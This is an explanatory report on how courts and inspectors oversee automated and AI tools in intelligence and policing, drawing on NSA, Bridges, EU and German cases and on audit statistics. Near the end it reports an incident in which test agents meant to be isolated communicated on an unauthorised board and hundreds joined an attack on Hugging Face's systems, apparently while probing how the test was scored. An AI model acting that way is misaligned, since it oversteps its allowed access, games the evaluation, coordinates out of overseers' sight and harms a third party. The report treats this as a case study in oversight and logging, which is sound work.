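The NSA also kept an "alert list" of phone numbers. Every day, software compared the list with incoming call records and flagged any matches for counterterrorism staff. In August 2006, the NSA told the court that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it had passed the test. It repeated much the same description in every report until December 2008. In fact, the list included any phone number that interested the analysts. On 15 January 2009, it held 17,835 numbers, of which 1,935, or 11 per cent, had passed.

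The software was simple. It used no machine learning and checked whether numbers on one list appeared in another. The failure was in how people understood the system and described it to each other. An NSA lawyer who drafted the 2006 description asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", and nobody corrected it. The NSA later said that the people who reviewed the draft had understood its terms differently. Some staff thought the court's limits applied only to "archived" records, not to those that had just arrived, a reading that the court said "strains credulity". The NSA also admitted that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system's architecture.

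Government lawyers uncovered the mistake. According to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of US* (2009), the lawyers attended an NSA briefing on 9 January and emailed the agency the same day to check that they had understood how the list worked. The government notified the court six days later. The department conceded that the descriptions were inaccurate and that the court had never authorised this use of the list.

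The judges then could not establish whether the NSA was obeying the rest of their order. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the call records with 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had tested, without realising which records they were searching. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. Two analysts then searched with another 280 untested numbers. In February 2009, the NSA found a second automated tool that had been breaking the rules since 2006.

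The court let the NSA keep collecting records because the government insisted that they were vital to national security. But it barred analysts from searching them for intelligence unless the court approved the particular search or there was an imminent threat to life. The judges did not need to learn the system's architecture themselves, because they required the agency to do so. To regain normal access, the government had to review the whole system and swear that it had tested any technical fixes and shown that they worked. The NSA examined 248 sub-components and found nine new areas of concern.

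Checking three numbers could have exposed the false description much earlier. If an inspector had picked them at random from the January 2009 list and asked to see the approval for each, the chance that all three had one would have been about one in 800.

### Facial recognition that nobody had tested for bias

South Wales Police used a program called AFR Locate to compare faces on live camera footage with a watchlist. When it found a possible match, an officer looked at the two faces before anyone approached the person. Edward Bridges challenged two uses of the program, in December 2017 and March 2018. One of his complaints was that the police had never found out whether the program made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. The Equality Act requires public authorities to consider the risk of discrimination.

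The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020) describes evidence from three witnesses on whether the police's facial recognition software was biased. A police officer had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. He classed 98 per cent of the people in the correct alerts and 98.5 per cent of those in the false alerts as "white north European", and concluded that he had seen no bias. Anil Jain, a computer scientist giving evidence for Bridges, said that facial recognition software can be biased when its training data contain too few faces from some groups. He couldn't say whether this software was biased, because he had no access to its training data. An employee of the manufacturer's group said that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the exact mix was a commercial secret.

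The officer's figures could not show whether wrong alerts were more common for people outside the white group, because he didn't know who had walked past the cameras without causing an alert. About three of the 208 wrong alerts involved people outside that group. If the cameras had scanned 100,000 people and 1,500 of them were outside the group, wrong alerts would have been equally common for both groups, at about two per 1,000 people. If only 300 were outside it, wrong alerts would have been about five times as common for them. The police could not recover the real number, because the program immediately deleted almost all the faces that caused no alert, to protect privacy. Someone would have had to test the program separately on faces of people whose identities were known.

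A lower court had been reassured by the fact that an officer checked every match. The Court of Appeal was not, because people also make mistakes when they identify strangers, and because the duty required the police to find out about the program itself, regardless of what happened to any one person. The judges declined to decide which expert was right. They ruled against the police because the force had "never sought to satisfy themselves", either directly or through an independent check, that the program was free of unacceptable bias. The manufacturer's secrecy might be understandable, but it did not excuse the police, and neither did the fact that the program was a pilot.

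The judges also found the deployments unlawful because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, a finding that required no technical knowledge. The court declared that the police had broken the law but did not order them to stop using facial recognition, and the parties agreed that a declaration was enough.

To rule on bias, the judges needed to understand only that unbalanced training data can make a program worse at recognising some groups, and that there had been no test for this. Non-specialists can easily apply such a rule, but it will be harder to apply when a police force has commissioned a poor test, because a judge will then have to say what is wrong with it. The rule also leaves a large gap in national security, because the Equality Act does not impose this duty on MI5, MI6 or GCHQ.

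### Passenger records and self-learning systems

Under an EU directive, airlines send passenger records to a national unit in each country, which uses software to look for possible terrorists and serious criminals. The software compares the records with databases of wanted people and with criteria that officials have set in advance, such as a pattern of travel. An official must review each match before passing it on. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, upheld the directive but read strict limits into it.

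The judges were interpreting a law that applied across the EU, so they did not examine any one country's software. They did have European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, when reviewers found that the software had wrongly matched at least five out of six of the people it identified. The court called this number "fairly substantial" but did not think it made the system unsuitable, provided the human review worked properly.

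As with the security alerts described earlier, even accurate software can produce a figure like this. If one passenger in 100,000 is a genuine match and the software finds all of them, five out of six matches will be wrong even if it wrongly flags only about one harmless passenger in 20,000. The figure also combines database matches with matches to criteria, so the judges couldn't tell from it which method caused more of the errors. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, pointed out that the court never said how many false positives would be too many or addressed the base-rate problem, which someone had raised at the hearing.

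The court was much firmer about machine learning, holding that the requirement to set criteria in advance rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. A reviewer might then be unable to check the match properly, and a passenger might be unable to show a court that the match was discriminatory.

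These two objections apply to different systems. A neural network that developers train, freeze and test before use can't change its own criteria, but it may still be impossible to say why it flagged someone. Anyone could read the criteria of a simple points system that updated its own weights every night, but no official would have approved the latest ones. The ruling clearly covers the points system. It is less clear whether it covers the frozen neural network, and many of the classifiers that agencies might want to use are of that kind. A Verfassungsblog post also described the passage as ambiguous about whether officials may use machine learning to help choose criteria that then stay fixed.

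The court's other conditions give a judge more to examine. The criteria must include facts that reduce suspicion as well as facts that raise it, and officials must review the criteria regularly to reduce false positives. Reviewers must have objective standards for checking a match, and the unit must keep records of what they did. If a reviewer's conclusion differs from the software's result, the reviewer's conclusion takes priority.

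A passenger need not see the criteria at first, but must be able to understand how they work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If the case is heard, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs apply them, and so must the passenger, except where this would threaten state security. In the most sensitive cases, the judge may therefore have to understand the program without help from the passenger's side.

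### Judging the law instead of the software

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court avoided much of this difficulty in February 2023, when it ruled on laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg. The laws allowed police to link their databases and analyse the combined data automatically. Police in Hesse did this with a platform from the US company Palantir.

The judges considered what the Hesse and Hamburg laws would permit rather than what the police were currently doing. Whether Hesse's software used machine learning therefore mattered little, because the law would allow a later version to use it. The court held that automated analysis can be lawful, but that it becomes more intrusive as police use more data and more open-ended methods. For the most intrusive forms, police need signs of a specific danger to something as important as a person's life. Neither law set adequate limits, so the court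 struck down Hamburg's and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own.

The court warned that self-learning systems could depart from what people had programmed and become increasingly hard to follow. It did not ban them, but said that a law allowing them needs special safeguards. Reviewing the law lets judges act before anyone is harmed and without seeing secret code. But it can't show whether the software police use is any good, even when the law is well drafted.

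*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes how a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the credit agency had actually used her data. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might be.

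The credit agency objected that this would reveal trade secrets. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an adviser to the court had said that a company should give disputed details to a regulator or judge, who would decide how much the person could see. The court agreed. The case shows how a judge can examine a secret method without publishing it. A security court could use a similar procedure, although this case was about consumer credit and the EU's data protection regulation does not cover national security.

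### What each remedy asks of a judge

These courts chose different remedies, and the remedies demand different kinds of understanding.

| Remedy | What the judge needs to understand | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid a technique | How it differs from techniques that remain lawful | A permitted system has the same fault |
| Require fixed criteria | What the criteria are and why they fit the purpose | The criteria are fixed but wrong or discriminatory |
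| Require human review of each match | What reviewers can see and how often they disagree with the software | Reviewers follow the software out of habit |
| Require testing | Whether the test resembles real use and what errors it found | The agency tests the wrong thing |
| Appoint a technical adviser | Enough to question the adviser and use the answers | The adviser sees only what the agency shows |
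| Suspend access until the agency can explain the system | Whether the agency's account is complete and supported | Useful intelligence goes unread in the meantime |

Forbidding a technique seems easiest for a judge with no technical training, but the ban has to cover the right systems. The EU court banned systems that change themselves, although part of its concern was that nobody could understand the result.

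A judge can easily rely on human review by simply trusting the reviewer, but that would be a mistake given the evidence on automation bias. There is some reason for confidence in the passenger cases, where reviewers rejected at least five out of six matches and so were clearly not approving everything the software found. But these figures don't show whether reviewers rejected real suspects, or whether the matches they accepted were right. A blind recheck of a sample, as suggested earlier for closed security alerts, could show both.

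Testing gives a judge the most useful information about error rates, but she has to be able to interpret the results. In Bridges, the court could see that the police officer's 290 alerts were the wrong evidence because they left out everyone the program had not flagged. A judge would probably miss a less obvious flaw unless an expert pointed it out. For example, the program might have been tested on clear passport photographs when the police use it on blurred camera footage.

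Since 2015, US law has allowed the surveillance court to appoint outside advisers with expertise in communications technology, who can spot that kind of flaw. However, an adviser who read the NSA's 2006 report would have found nothing technically implausible in it. To find the error, the adviser would have had to look at the list or talk to the people who ran it.

Suspending access is the least precise remedy, but it works even when nobody in the courtroom understands the system. It also gives the agency a strong reason to learn how its own system works. A court will be reluctant to suspend access while the government says lives are at risk, which is presumably why the 2009 order allowed emergency searches.

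### Does judicial review suit automated decisions?

Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, considered in *AI and Public Law* how English courts would have to adapt. This was a lecture to government lawyers in November 2025, so his suggestions are not law. Most of his examples come from visas, welfare and local government, where there is less secrecy than in intelligence work.

In an ordinary judicial review, the judge reads written statements. She rarely hears a witness or an expert and doesn't usually order the authority to hand over documents. Instead, the authority owes the court a duty of candour, which means giving a full account of the relevant facts even when they hurt its case. This works reasonably well when the two sides agree on what happened and argue about the law. When a decision comes from a system that outsiders can't understand, Sales thinks that courts may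 need to:

- admit more expert evidence and let each side question the other's experts;
- let a small group of people see commercially secret code in confidence;
- apply the duty of candour before a claim begins, so that people can find out whether they have a case;
- extend the usual three-month limit for bringing a claim;
- make the authority explain how the system works if there are signs of a fault affecting many people.

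The last change would probably matter most in a security case. A person on a secret list can't prove that the software is flawed, because only the agency has the evidence. If the agency must explain the system and can't, it risks losing the case. The duty of candour is much weaker on its own, because an authority can only disclose what it knows. The NSA lawyer who asked colleagues to check his draft seems to have tried to be candid, but the court still received a false account.

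Sales describes three reasons why a system may be opaque: someone keeps it secret, the people reviewing it can't read code, or it is too complex for anyone to follow. The facial recognition program was secret and may also have been too complex. The alert list doesn't fit any of the three well. The court was allowed to know about it and the method was simple, but the people who each knew part of how it worked used the same words to mean different things. Better explanation methods or simpler software would not have solved that problem.

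Sales also discusses reasons that an authority gives after someone has challenged a decision. Courts usually distrust such reasons when they come from people, who may be tempted to invent a better reason than the one they had. Sales would allow somewhat more room for automated systems, because they often can't give reasons on the spot, but he would look carefully at any case where the responsible official can't explain the output. A court that accepts later reasons for a system's output should ask whether anyone has tested if they reflect how the system produced it.

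On human oversight, he suggests that a decision may be lawful if the official had the authority and competence to overrule the software and considered all the relevant data. An official can easily claim to have met these conditions, so a court would learn more from how often officials overrule the software and what happens when they do.

The hardest problem he raises is that an AI system's errors are often visible only in statistics, which the Supreme Court considers courts poorly equipped to analyse. Partly for that reason, it held in 2021 that judges should review a government policy by asking whether the policy itself requires officials to act unlawfully in a material and identifiable number of cases, not whether it creates an "unacceptable" risk of unfairness. Bridges might never have been able to show that the program was biased against any particular person, but a test on 10,000 faces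 could have shown whether it was biased in general.

Courts that cannot inspect a system could refer questions about it to an expert "algorithm commission" able to examine its code, an option Sales mentions in a footnote. The commission could report how often the system goes wrong and for whom, and leave judges to decide whether that is lawful. In secret cases, its members would also need security clearance and direct access to the agency's systems.

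### Should judges demand explanations?

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argued in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that judges should decide what counts as a good explanation without waiting for legislators or companies to do so. Judges will encounter algorithms in criminal, civil and administrative cases, and can ask for explanations suited to each. Someone facing a longer sentence because of a risk score needs different information than a court does when it reviews an agency's use of a model. As judges accept some explanations and reject others, developers will learn what to build. Sales cites the article in suggesting that courts explore when an authority should have to explain its system.

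Working case by case spares judges from having to write a single definition of an explanation for technology that keeps changing. In the 2025 credit ruling, for example, the court started from what one customer needed in order to challenge a refusal. But judges only see the systems that someone challenges. Bridges could sue because the police used their cameras openly, while almost nobody whose number was on the NSA's alert list could have known it was there.

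In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Deeks argues that national security work is already a black box to most outsiders because it is secret, and that using an AI system whose reasoning is hard to follow puts a second black box inside the first. Outsiders then find it even harder to tell whether an agency is acting lawfully and competently, and the agency's own officials may not be able to explain its decisions. Her earlier proposal is therefore weakest where it is most needed, and secret systems need overseers who can investigate without waiting for someone to sue.

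The 2009 order supports her argument about secrecy but fits less well with the part about AI. The alert list shows that officials can lose track of a system any of them could have understood. Agencies and overseers who concentrate on how hard neural networks are to understand may miss mistakes in an ordinary database, which are often easier to find and fix.

The main reply to these worries is that courts already judge evidence they couldn't produce themselves. Judges decide cases about DNA, surgery and collapsed bridges without being scientists, surgeons or engineers. Sales similarly says that scrutinising machine learning will raise many of the same difficulties as other technical and statistical questions. A judge can ask each expert what they tested, how often their method is wrong and what would change their mind, and then compare the answers.

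The reply is persuasive when both sides have an expert who can examine the same evidence. In Bridges, the manufacturer's witness knew something about the training data but worked for a company with a product to defend, while the independent expert had never seen the data. Even a thorough understanding of facial recognition would not have let the judges work out who was right. The NSA case had no second expert. Courts can probably handle AI evidence about as well as other expert evidence, but only if someone independent can inspect the system.

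The judgments also don't show how well judges understood what they were told, since a judge can write a clear and confident summary of an account that is wrong. In the experiments described earlier, explanations often made volunteers more willing to accept an answer without making them better at spotting errors. A mock trial could test whether judges have the same problem. Several judges would read the same invented case, in which the agency says staff have approved every name on a list but a log shows they have approved only one in nine. Some judges would receive only the agency's statement and the log, while others would also have an adviser or an opposing expert. The organisers could count how many in each group noticed the contradiction.

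### Computer evidence in ordinary trials

Some AI outputs from security work may become evidence in criminal trials. In the United States, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party who calls an expert to show that the testimony is probably based on enough data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party might avoid that test by presenting a program's output without an expert. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard to the output itself, with an exception for simple scientific instruments.

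The federal courts' rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the normal timetable for rule changes, it could not take effect before December 2027. It would require judges to examine a program's data and methods before a jury heard the result, but it would not apply to warrant applications.

In 1999 Parliament repealed a rule that had required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly, and English courts then presumed that it was unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Post Office used data from its Horizon accounting system to prosecute people who ran its branches, and many were convicted over losses that Horizon's faults may have created. The defendants had little chance of proving the system wrong, because the Post Office and its supplier held the technical records. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked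 for evidence on changing the presumption.

Presuming that a computer works properly is especially unhelpful for a system that produces probabilities. A facial recognition program can work as its designers intended and still be wrong in 208 of 290 alerts. The NSA's software also did what its engineers built it to do. A court therefore needs evidence of how often a system is wrong in cases like the one before the court, and of whether the system does what the agency's lawyers say.

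## Checking how a system is used after approval

Judges and courts consider an AI system as it was on a particular day. An inspector must later check whether the system still works as the agency described and whether the people using it do what the agency promised.

### Why an approval goes out of date

A UK interception warrant normally lasts six months, and developers may retrain a model several times in that period. In the invented warrant case, a program scored 100,000 accounts. At a threshold of 0.80, it flagged 90 of the 100 hostile accounts and 999 harmless ones (1 per cent), so about 8 per cent of its flags were right. Suppose the developers retrain the program and the new version gives every account a slightly higher score. With the threshold still at 0.80, it flags the same 90 hostile accounts but 2 per cent of the harmless ones, so only 4.3 per cent of its flags are right.

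Suppose nobody changes the program, but half the hackers close their accounts. The program flags 45 of the remaining 50 hackers and the same 999 harmless accounts, so its precision is again 4.3 per cent.

An inspector who knew only that precision had halved couldn't tell which of these had happened. The inspector could tell from the number of flags, which rises to 2,088 in the first case and falls to 1,044 in the second. In the first case, the agency can deal with the problem by raising the threshold or going back to the old version. In the second, the software is working as before, and the agency has to ask whether the search is still proportionate.

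A tool can also get worse when another tool changes. Suppose one program selects messages and passes them to a second, and each catches 90 per cent of what it should. If their misses are unrelated, the pair catches 81 per cent. An update that cuts the first program's rate to 70 per cent cuts the pair's to 63 per cent. The team that runs the second program may not notice, because its own test results haven't changed.

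The Technology Advisory Panel's assessment aid includes questions about retraining and testing for agencies to answer at the concept stage, according to UKAuthority's *New framework published for use of AI as part of investigatory powers*. Those answers can go out of date. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which has dealt with about 180 AI products from large technology companies, wants developers to treat their original risk assessments as "living documents", according to Legal 500's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2026 AI Insight Report* (2026).

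IPCO already has a procedure of this kind for undercover officers. Before a long deployment can continue, IPCO inspects the operation, writes a report and obtains a Judicial Commissioner's approval. The same procedure would suit an AI tool that many warrant applications rely on. It would take up inspectors' time, so it would be sensible to require it after any change that could alter whom the tool flags, and on a fixed date in case nobody reports a change.

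### The records an inspector needs

An inspector can reconstruct one use of the program in the warrant case from six records. The entries here are invented.

| Record | Example | What the inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, in use since 4 March | Whether the agency tested and described this version |
| Threshold | 0.80, set by the team leader | Whether anyone has widened the search |
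| Inputs | The account's login times and server contacts, as they stood that morning | Whether the program used data it should not have had |
| Output | Score of 0.93, ranked 41st | Whether the same inputs still produce this score |
| Person's decision | Analyst opened the account at 10:14 and recommended interception at 11:02 because of a server contact | Whether anyone examined the output, and why they accepted it |
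| Outcome | Harmless: the owner was a security researcher | How often flags like this prove wrong |

Software should record the first four automatically, because nobody will remember a version number months later. The outcome may become known much later or never, and until then it should be recorded as "unknown". Inspectors should count the unknowns. If an agency reports that 90 per cent of its flags were right but knows the outcome of only 50 out of 400, it has confirmed 45. The true share for all 400 could be anywhere from 11 to 99 per cent.

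The agency also needs to keep the old model. With the right version and inputs, a panel member can run the case again instead of relying on someone's description of it. This may be impossible if the model runs on a supplier's computers and the supplier withdraws it, so the contract has to cover this possibility.

Keeping the inputs for every account would reduce privacy by creating a second copy of data on 100,000 people, nearly all of them harmless. A reasonable compromise is to keep full entries for flagged accounts, totals for the rest, and full entries for a small random sample of unflagged accounts that only inspectors can open. Inspectors need that sample to look for hackers the program missed.

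Agencies don't always keep good records even of physical objects. Martin reported that after IPCO published its 2025 annual report in October 2026, GCHQ admitted its system for tracking removable storage had been "not sufficiently robust". IPCO had raised the underlying problems several years earlier. A model version is easier to lose track of than a memory stick because it can be replaced without any visible physical change.

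Reports of errors can't fill these gaps. EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) says that four errors in 2025 met IPCO's definition of serious. But section 231 of the Investigatory Powers Act defines an error as a failure to comply with a legal requirement. If an agency follows every rule and the program still flags an innocent person, that usually isn't an error legally. Error reporting also relies heavily on agencies to report themselves, and they can't report a mistake that nobody has noticed.

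### How IPCO inspects AI

On 26 March 2025, IPCO (2025) announced its "Scope of Interest in AI". Its two main concerns are that AI may let authorities investigate more people and may change how far they intrude on their targets and on others.

Under the broad criteria for AI, a system can qualify by acting without human direction, changing as it takes in new data, or producing something new, such as a prediction, a picture or a passage of text. A language model that drafts warrant applications clearly counts, and so does the classifier in the warrant case. The simple rule in the courier case exposed 51 uninvolved people by flagging anyone who paid cash for three flights to the same city, but it is harder to say whether that rule counts as AI. It doesn't adapt, and people could argue about whether it makes a prediction.

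IPCO can inspect such a rule because it oversees the use of investigatory powers with or without AI. The risk is that an inspector asks detailed questions about the neural network and none about the rule. The NSA's alert list was about as simple, and judges were misled about it for more than two years.

Inspectors use the Scope of Interest as the basis for "information gathering discussions" about how authorities use AI. These discussions are a sensible start, but they work only if the authority knows which of its software uses AI. A supplier can add an AI feature to ordinary office software in an update, which makes the authority's earlier answers out of date. Inspectors could also ask to see the list of installed software and its recent changes.

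Suppose an inspector asks whether a tool is still accurate, and the agency replies that it is 99 per cent accurate. A member of the Technology Advisory Panel at the inspection could suggest asking instead how many of the flags produced by version 3.2 since March the agency has followed up, and how many were right. If an engineer answers that "performance on the validation set is stable", the panel member can explain that the agency has retested the tool on old cases but has not yet checked it on new ones.

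In 2024, members joined inspections at MI5, MI6, GCHQ, the National Crime Agency, the Metropolitan Police and Police Scotland. They can't attend many. Computer Weekly reported that they divide their time about equally between advising judges, joining inspections and following new technology. On 20 contracted days a year, that gave each of the six members at the time about seven days for inspections, or 40 days in total. IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024. (Calder says she works more than her contracted days.)

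Some of IPCO's new software could help more than extra meetings would. IPCO is building a feature that lets Judicial Commissioners flag a warrant for inspectors to review. The judge in the courier case could flag the agency's promise to delete its notes on 186 uninvolved people, and an inspector could later check whether the agency had deleted them. In early 2025, inspectors also began examining some law enforcement records remotely, which saves travel and could let them compare several forces at once. But IPCO has warned that further cuts to its funding could mean fewer or less thorough inspections.

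### How Canada and Australia divide the work

Canada assigns approval and later review to different bodies. The Intelligence Commissioner reviews whether the minister's or director's conclusions are reasonable before approving certain activities of the country's signals intelligence and security agencies, which can then begin. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency examines what agencies have done. In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) handles both approval and review.

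The Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Intelligence Commissioner's 2025 Annual Report tabled in Parliament* (2026) reports that the Commissioner considered 14 authorisations in 2025, approving 13 in full and one in part. He also made 33 "remarks", which raise legal or factual concerns without changing the decision. None of the highlights his office published concerns AI, but remarks would suit AI tools well. A judge who is satisfied that a search is lawful but uneasy about an old test of the AI tool involved could approve the search and record the concern for the next application and for whoever reviews the search.

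Separating approval from review means reviewers don't have to criticise approvals given by their own organisation. The British arrangement makes it easier for judges to pass information to inspectors, and the new flagging feature should also help. There is no good evidence on which arrangement catches more misuse of AI.

Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security has held an inquiry into how agencies use AI, according to FIORC's *2025 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council*, which summarises a meeting of oversight bodies from five allied countries. An inquiry can compare the same kind of tool across agencies and find shared faults that an inspection of one agency may miss. IPCO could get some of this benefit from a thematic inspection, like the one it ran on undercover officers across the UK in 2024.

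### How much people can check

Agencies often promise that a person will check every output. The security team in an earlier example received 1,095 alerts a day, of which 95 were real. At ten minutes each,

1,095 × 10 = 10,950 minutes, or about 182 hours a day.

A reviewer who spends six hours a day on alerts can check 36, so the team needs about 30 reviewers on duty. Alerts also arrive at weekends, so if each reviewer works five days a week, the team has to employ about 43, before allowing for holidays and illness.

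With only five reviewers, each alert would get about 100 seconds. The reviewers could still log an approval or rejection for all 1,095. An inspector should therefore compare the number of decisions with the hours that reviewers worked. This comparison needs no technical knowledge, and it can show that a promised check could not have happened.

Reducing false alerts with better software costs less than hiring more reviewers. If the team cut its false alerts from 1,000 to 100 a day and still caught the 95 real attacks, five or six reviewers could check every alert properly.

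Inspectors can't check everything either, so they take samples. Suppose an inspector examines 300 decisions chosen at random and finds no fault. If *p* is the share of all decisions that are faulty, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1 per cent.

The inspector can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the fault rate is below about 1 per cent. An agency that makes 50,000 such decisions a year could still make nearly 500 faulty ones. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the inspector would need to check about 3,000 decisions and find no faults.

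Even the 1 per cent figure holds only if the inspector recognises every fault in the sample. An inspector who notices only half of them can rule out only fault rates above about 2 per cent. The inspector must also choose the sample, because the agency might leave out awkward cases without meaning to.

Random samples are poor at finding faults concentrated in a small group of decisions. If 2 per cent of decisions concern messages in a language the developers never tested, and 10 per cent of those decisions are faulty, the overall fault rate is 0.2 per cent. A random sample of 300 decisions then has only a 45 per cent chance of including a faulty one, while a random sample of 30 from that group alone has a 96 per cent chance. Reading 300 files at ten minutes each would also take over eight working days, more than a panel member's share of time for inspections. A member can help most by suggesting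 which group to examine.

### Does a human approval protect anyone?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee software used by governments. He argued that people are generally unable to provide this oversight because they follow bad advice from the software and overrule good advice. The policies also do harm by making faulty tools look acceptable, and they can shift blame from those who bought or built a tool to the person who approved its output.

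Green proposed that an agency should have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Intelligence agencies can't publish all of this, so a body such as IPCO would have to do much of the reviewing on the public's behalf.

Evidence from hiring supports his concern. The UK's data protection regulator gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about their hiring software. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), many organisations believed their tools only supported human decisions when in practice the tools were deciding alone. Those employers may have been sincere, so an inspector needs evidence of what reviewers do as well as the agency's description of it.

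Privacy International (2026) wants the law to prohibit some uses of AI by intelligence agencies, especially in automated decision-making. It also points out that agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. A ban on automated decisions would be easy to get round if a decision counted as human whenever a person clicked "approve", even if that person did so 1,095 times a day.

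As well as requiring approval, the EU's AI Act requires developers, under Article 14, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can lift this rule for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

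The two-person rule works only if the second check is independent. If each reviewer misses 40 per cent of wrong matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 16 per cent. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and follows it, together they still miss 40 per cent.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, so the rules for a police force's software may not apply to an intelligence agency's copy of it. The EU has approved a set of amendments, called the AI Omnibus, that delay the duties for high-risk systems (DAC Beachcroft, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, July 2026).

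The case for human approval is still good. Analysts at the university security centre knew that a suspicious-looking tunnel was normal on their network, information the agent lacked. Reviewers of EU passenger records stopped at least five out of six of the software's matches from going further. Green's argument is strongest against agencies that assume the human check works, and they can answer it by measuring how well the check works.

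An inspector cannot tell how well reviewers catch errors from the share of outputs they overrule alone. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and each team overrules 50. The first team catches 40 of the wrong outputs, so its reviewers are useful. The second catches only three, little better than the two or three it would catch on average by picking 50 outputs at random. To tell the teams apart, the inspector needs the correct answers for a sample of cases.

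An agency could set a standard before testing its reviewers, for example that they must catch at least 60 per cent of planted errors while rejecting no more than 5 per cent of correct outputs. If the reviewers failed, the agency could keep them but could no longer cite them as a safeguard in a warrant application. It would have to narrow the search, find independent evidence or improve the tool. The right figures depend on the harm at stake, and a judge should be able to see the figures.

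When a system works quickly, people may be unable to approve each output. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), an article by Stuart Nelson of the innovation company Plexal, argues that human control is necessary but may not keep up with systems that act on their own. In network defence, a person could instead approve limits in advance on what the software does by itself. For example, it might block a suspicious connection for ten minutes without asking but need someone's permission to disable an account.

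### When the system is an agent

An agent might take 60 actions before it returns a file on a suspect. Someone who approves the file has not reviewed those actions, and the file may not show a search that the agent should never have made. The UK's data protection regulator addressed this problem in a November 2026 report on advertising. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026) summarises the regulator's view that meaningful oversight takes more than reviewing results afterwards, and that organisations should know the agent's objectives, what personal data it can reach, what it may do and when a person can step in.

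Security agencies need the same information, and an inspector needs records that contain it. The six records above would have to cover every step the agent took, including searches whose results it discarded and messages it sent to other agents. The agent must not be able to edit these records.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to work out afterwards what agents did. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of its agents when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

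In August, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

One person would need about 194 six-hour days to read 70,000 items at a minute each. A random sample of 300 could have estimated how common something was, but it would have had only about a 0.4 per cent chance of including any particular message, such as the one that first proposed the attack. To reconstruct events, investigators have to trace who wrote what and which agents acted on it.

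METR had stronger evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. That caution is sensible, because a model's written account of its reasons may leave out what influenced it. An inspector should likewise record an agent's actions as findings and its motives as an interpretation.

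The agents' messages gave investigators a lot of information, but an agency shouldn't count on agents to write so much down. It also shouldn't wait for an investigation to read what they write. Agents that are meant to be isolated should exchange no messages, so a single message is a reason to stop them. Software can raise the alarm before anyone has worked out what the message means.
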